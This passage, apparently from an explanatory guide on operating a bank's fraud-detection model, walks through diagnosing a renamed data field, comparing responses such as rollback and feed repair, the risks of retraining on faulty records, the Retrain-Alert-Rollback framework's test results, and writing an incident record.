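A sale and a broken field both increase the number of flagged payments and reduce precision, so the missing values and the segment are more useful for telling them apart. These patterns aren't fully reliable. If software fills in blanks before anyone counts them, a broken field will show no missing values. A fault can also make payments look safer, which reduces the number flagged. If thieves switch from a method the model catches to one it misses, both the number flagged and precision may fall, as when the thieves in the earlier example learned to stay below €300.

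Tax and colleagues call it an open problem to detect changes in what a field means without raising false alarms when users' behaviour changes. In their example, a registration page changes the customer's age from a required field to an optional one. The team that owns the page may see this as a minor improvement and not think to tell the fraud team.

A real data fault can also look like an attack. On 18 November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic, caused many websites to show error pages. Cloudflare (2025) explains that a change to a database's permissions had made the database write repeated entries into a file of features for the company's bot-detection system, which doubled the file's size. *Massive Cloudflare outage was triggered by file that suddenly doubled in size* quotes the chief executive, Matthew Prince, as saying that engineers at first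 wrongly suspected a huge attack. ilert's *Postmortem Library* reports that their suspicion grew because Cloudflare's status page, which runs outside the company's network, happened to fail briefly at the same time. The engineers eventually stopped the file from spreading and replaced it with an earlier version.

### Comparing the responses

The model owner now knows the cause, but the supplier may take hours to respond. Here is what each option might achieve in a full day:

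| Response | Time until it works | Cases for reviewers | Frauds they find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing and check cases at random | None | 4,000, of which they check 2,500 | 625 |
| Raise the threshold for all payments | Minutes | 2,500 | 750 |
| Raise the threshold for online payments only | Minutes | 2,500 | 800 |
| Use hand-written rules for online payments | An hour | 2,500 | 670 |
| Return to an older model that doesn't use the field | An hour | 2,500 | 850 |
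| Repair the feed | Hours or days | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| Retrain on the new records | Days | 2,500 | 850 at best |

Repairing the feed is the only option that restores the missing information. The bank may not need the supplier for this, because its own engineers can change the code to read the field under its new name. They can then rescore the payments still in the queue, and most of the legitimate ones will drop below the threshold.

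Raising the threshold is quick and easy to reverse, but it lets through some frauds that the model would normally catch. Raising it for shop payments as well would needlessly let through frauds there, since those payments still have correct scores.

Hand-written rules are cruder than a model, and thieves can work them out. Tax and colleagues recommend them mainly for covering a new kind of attack until the model has learned to recognise it. But a bank also needs a fallback in case the model stops entirely. Mao and colleagues note that when a fraud system takes too long to decide, the payment generally goes through, so a bank without a fallback would in effect approve every payment while the model was down.

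Rollback works only if the fault doesn't affect the earlier version. Suppose M13, the model before M14, also uses the device field, but M12 doesn't. Returning to M13 wouldn't help. M12 would work normally, though it is older and misses more fraud. The bank can switch to M12 at an hour's notice only if it has kept the model and the code for its features in working order.

The model owner's best choice is to use M12 for online payments at once and return to M14 when engineers have repaired the feed.

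### Why retraining can make things worse

Retraining the model on the new records would probably return the number of flagged payments to normal, but it wouldn't solve the problem. The device field now has the same value for every online payment, so the model can't learn anything from it. After days of work, the bank would have a model no better than one without the field.

The real damage would come after the repair. Suppose that 20,000 of the bank's 200,000 daily online payments come from new devices:

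| Online payments | Payments | Frauds | Fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New device | 20,000 | 900 | 4.5% |
| Known device | 180,000 | 300 | 0.17% |
| All, recorded as "new device" during the fault | 200,000 | 1,200 | 0.6% |

A model trained on the faulty records would learn that online payments from new devices have a fraud rate of 0.6%. Once the field worked again, the model would underestimate the risk of payments from truly new devices by a factor of 7.5. It would also have no examples of online payments from known devices.

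*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example, in which a code change sets one feature to −1 for some live records. The model keeps making predictions, but they are less accurate. The live records later become training data, so the next version of the model is trained on the faulty values.

A related problem is that refitting an anomaly detector on recent data can make it treat an attack as normal. Suppose one of a detector's features is the number of payments an online gift-card shop received in the past hour, which averages 100 with a standard deviation of 20. Thieves testing stolen cards push it to 400, which is (400 − 100) / 20 = 15 standard deviations above average. After ten days of this, an engineer refits the detector on the past 30 days. The average is now 200 and the standard deviation about 143, so 400 payments an hour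 is only 1.4 standard deviations above average. The detector would probably stop flagging the attack.

Before the bank retrains the detector, someone has to look at the unusual payments and exclude the fraudulent ones from the training data. If the bank excluded every flagged payment instead, the detector could never adapt to honest changes, such as customers starting to buy their groceries online. The bank could also run the old and new versions side by side for a few days and have reviewers check payments that only the old version flags.

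### Fixed rules for retraining and rollback

Sadeghian and colleagues have tried to turn such decisions into rules that software can follow. Their framework, Retrain-Alert-Rollback (RAR), retrains a model only if it passes three gates:

1. A drift detector, such as ADWIN, has reported a change.
2. At least 70% of the cases in the training window have labels.
3. The model's accuracy has fallen by at least five percentage points.

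They measure the fall against a period that ends 200 cases before the estimated start of the drift, because detectors take time to react and the cases just before that point may already be affected.

If the detector reports a change but there are too few labels or accuracy has fallen too little, the software keeps the current model and alerts a person. It also sends an alert if the detector has reported no change but accuracy falls or the data look unreliable.

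A retrained model then has a trial release, which engineers call a *canary*. At first it handles 20% of cases, until 300 of them have labels. If it does well enough, it handles all cases until another 600 have labels, while the old model makes predictions in the background for comparison. The software returns to the old model if the new one does clearly worse, if the incoming data are corrupt, or if the new model does worse than always guessing the commonest answer. To become permanent, the new model must also satisfy

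z = (a − b) / √(a + b) ≥ 1

where a is the number of cases that only the new model got right, and b is the number that only the old one got right. With 60 and 45 such cases, z is 1.46 and the new model stays. With 50 and 45, z is 0.51 and the old one returns.

After a rollback, the software pauses retraining. If corrupt data caused the rollback, retraining cannot resume until 200 cases in a row are clean or a time limit expires. If the new model simply performed badly, the pause is shorter, and the software can end it early if accuracy falls severely, enough labels are available and the data are clean.

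The framework would need a measure of performance other than accuracy at the example bank. Fraud is so rare there that always guessing "genuine" would be more accurate than the bank's model, so RAR would reject a useful model. Even missing every fraud would lower accuracy by less than five points. Sadeghian and colleagues acknowledge that their results might change if false alarms and missed cases had different costs.

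They also warn that automatic rollback in fields such as fraud detection can, without anyone noticing, restore a model that was retrained because of its known weaknesses, so they want a person involved.

### How the framework performed

Sadeghian and colleagues tested RAR on 13 streams of data, none of which involved fraud. Eight were public datasets about electricity, insects (three datasets), forest cover, weather, airlines and poker hands. The researchers made the other five by adding drift or corruption to some of these. They scored each method by its correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks.

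They had predicted that RAR would do at least as well as simpler methods everywhere, but it didn't. When retraining cost no more than one wrong prediction, the best average score on every stream went to, or was shared by, a method that retrained at regular intervals or after every detected drift. RAR did better at higher costs. On four streams it beat both of these methods and never retraining, but only within a certain range of costs:

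| Data | Cost of one retraining, in wrong predictions |
|---|---|
| Electricity, with corrupt data followed by drift | 41 to 1,013 |
| Forest cover | 146 to 1,706 |
| Forest cover, with added gradual drift | 162 to 1,984 |
| Electricity, with added sudden drift | 237 to 961 |

If retraining, testing and approval cost a bank €30,000 and each wrong prediction cost €100, the ratio would be 300, which is within all four ranges. But the ranges depend on how much retraining improves accuracy on each stream, so a bank would have to calculate its own range.

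Removing the trial release, and with it every rollback, improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams when the score penalized each retraining as much as one wrong prediction. The trial had rejected or delayed many new models that would have been better than the old ones. On the forest-cover data, RAR retrained about 60 times per run, compared with 99 times without the trial. When retraining is this frequent, a bad model does little harm because another soon replaces it. At a bank, a bad fraud model could stay in use for months before disputes revealed the problem, so these results don't justify dropping trials there.

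The test closest to the bank's incident used airline records with subtle corruption designed to evade the data filter. In 22 of 30 runs, RAR rolled back a new model after the corruption began. It still scored about 25,800 points lower than a method that retrained after every detected drift, on a stream of 539,383 cases. Sadeghian and colleagues attribute this to RAR's smaller training sets and a type of model poorly suited to the airline data. The corruption also lasted until the end of the data, so models trained on faulty records were never tested on repaired data.

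RAR avoided a lot of unnecessary retraining. On the five altered streams, it retrained between an eighth and a third as often as the drift-triggered method before the added change began. Having two kinds of hold also helped in one test, where real drift soon followed corrupt data. In all 30 runs, a single fixed hold was still blocking retraining when the drift arrived, while RAR's hold had already ended. RAR's accuracy was 67.0%, compared with 62.5% for the single hold. However, the researchers built that test after finding no benefit in an earlier one, so it shows only that the design can help.

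### Waiting for labels three times

Sadeghian and colleagues estimate the time from the start of a drift to the end of the trial as

L ≈ max(D, τ + 0.7W) + (τ + W₁/p) + (τ + W₂)

where D is the time to detect the drift, τ is the label delay and W is the length of the training window. W₁ and W₂ are the amounts of labelled data that the two stages of the trial need, and p is the share of cases that the new model handles in the first stage.

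The label delay appears three times because the bank has to wait for labels before training and again in each of the trial's two stages. With a delay of 60 days, the cycle takes at least 180 days, even if collecting the data takes no time. The framework also requires W to be at least τ / 0.3, or 200 days here, which raises the minimum to 320 days. If thieves change their methods every three months, the new model will be out of date before its trial ends.

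In the tests, RAR generally did better on streams where a full cycle fitted between changes. But only seven streams allowed this comparison, and one of the favourable results reversed with another type of model.

Reviewers' verdicts could shorten the cycle dramatically. If they arrive within a day, the three waits add up to three days instead of 180. Verdicts cover only flagged payments, but in a trial they can still show which model catches more fraud. For each model,

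recall = precision × flagged payments / all frauds

Suppose the bank assigns cards to the two models at random and sets the thresholds so that each model flags 0.25% of its payments. Both groups should then have the same fraud rate, so

recall of new model / recall of old model = precision of new model / precision of old model

If the new model's precision is 44% and the old one's is 40%, the new model catches 10% more fraud, which the bank can work out before it knows either model's recall. If the new model handled a fifth of the cards, it would flag about 500 payments a day and the old one 2,000. After a week, the standard error of the difference in precision would be about 0.9 percentage points, so a four-point gain would be clear unless the frauds were heavily clustered.

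The comparison assumes that reviewers are equally accurate for both models. If the new model flags a kind of fraud that reviewers mistake for honest spending, those flags will be counted as false alarms. The bank should therefore hide from reviewers which model flagged each case, keep the old model ready, and repeat the comparison when the disputes arrive.

Verdicts are less suitable as the only training data because they include hardly any ordinary payments. Training separate classifiers on verdicts and delayed labels, as Dal Pozzolo and colleagues did, avoids much of this problem. Mao and colleagues treat a reviewer's rejection as a strong sign of fraud but advise more caution with automatic rejections, since nobody has checked them.

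### When to retrain

Dasari reports that companies commonly retrain on a schedule, partly because there is little evidence about when a more sophisticated policy is better. Scheduled retraining is easy to plan, and Tax and colleagues say that online businesses have enough computing power to do it every day. But it happens whether or not the model needs it, and it can automatically train the model on faulty data. The usual alternative is to retrain whenever a detector reports a large shift, which can be wasteful when the shift is harmless.

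*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) argues that the best schedule depends on the cost of retraining, the cost of mistakes and the model's future performance. A simple version of this idea is to retrain if

daily loss that retraining would prevent × days of use before the next change > cost of retraining

Suppose a new fraud method causes 75 frauds a day at the example bank, each costing €100. If another change is likely in 60 days and a retrained model takes 20 days to prepare, the model will be useful for 40 days. Retraining would save 75 × €100 × 40 = €300,000, far more than its cost of €30,000. If the method caused only three frauds a day, retraining would save €12,000, too little to justify the cost. If the bank needed 180 days to prepare the model, retraining would save nothing in either case.

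The difficulty is predicting the next change. Sadeghian and colleagues tested a similar rule that used the average time between past detections. When they counted each retraining as equal to up to ten wrong predictions, the rule beat RAR on 10 of the 13 streams. When they counted it as equal to 1,000, the rule beat RAR on seven streams and lost on five. On two of those five, both based on forest-cover data, the rule had almost stopped retraining, and accuracy fell to 43% and 25%.

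Sadeghian and colleagues summarise other recent methods that deal with different parts of the decision. RCCDA (2025) sets thresholds for updating a model within a fixed budget. CALIPER (2026) uses unlabelled data to judge whether enough cases have arrived since a drift to retrain on. Drift2Act (2026) uses an upper estimate of the model's risk to choose among responses, from recalibrating the scores to retraining or rolling back. Another option is to update fraud-rate features daily, as Mao and colleagues do, which lets a model adapt somewhat between retrainings.

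The example bank could reasonably retrain every month if the training data pass their checks, and sooner if a confirmed loss is large enough to justify the cost. Dasari points out that the old model stays in use until its replacement is ready. If the old model misses an extra 500 frauds a day and the replacement takes 20 days, the bank would miss an extra 10,000 frauds, so it would need a temporary rule or a lower threshold in the meantime.

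### The incident record

After the bank repairs the device field, the model owner writes down what happened while people still remember it:

| Time (UTC), 9 September | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:00 | The supplier renames the device field |
| 11:00 | The model owner gets an alert about the number of flagged payments |
| 11:40 | She finds that the field is empty |
| 12:10 | The bank starts using M12 for online payments |
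| 16:30 | Engineers update the code to read the new name, and M14 returns |

The model was flagging about 62 extra legitimate payments an hour, so the fault had affected roughly 260 customers by 12:10. The record should include that estimate, the evidence for the cause, and who made each decision and why.

The bank took three hours to raise an alert about a field that had been completely empty since 08:00, because the completeness check ran after the software had replaced the blanks with "new device". If the check had run on the raw data every 15 minutes and required two breaches, it would have raised an alert by about 08:30, two and a half hours earlier, and spared about 155 customers a delay. The bank should move the check to the raw data, give blanks their own value, "unknown", and add suppliers' releases to its release log.

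Before relying on the new check, engineers should run it on the data from 9 September to confirm that it raises an alert, and on data from several normal months to count its false alarms.

The bank also needs to mark the faulty records in its log, which are about 71,000 online payments recorded with the wrong device value between 08:00 and 16:30. Otherwise, next month's scheduled retraining will include them. Engineers can restore the correct value if the supplier's original messages still contain it, or leave those payments out of the retraining.

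Staff should also keep a short record of false alarms. If a shop's annual sale caused the alert, they should add its date to the monitoring calendar so that next year's comparison allows for it. The record should include the explanations staff rejected and the evidence that ruled each one out. Cloudflare's engineers lost time because a coincidence made a faulty file look like an attack, and a team that has written down such a mistake is more likely to check for a recent change first.
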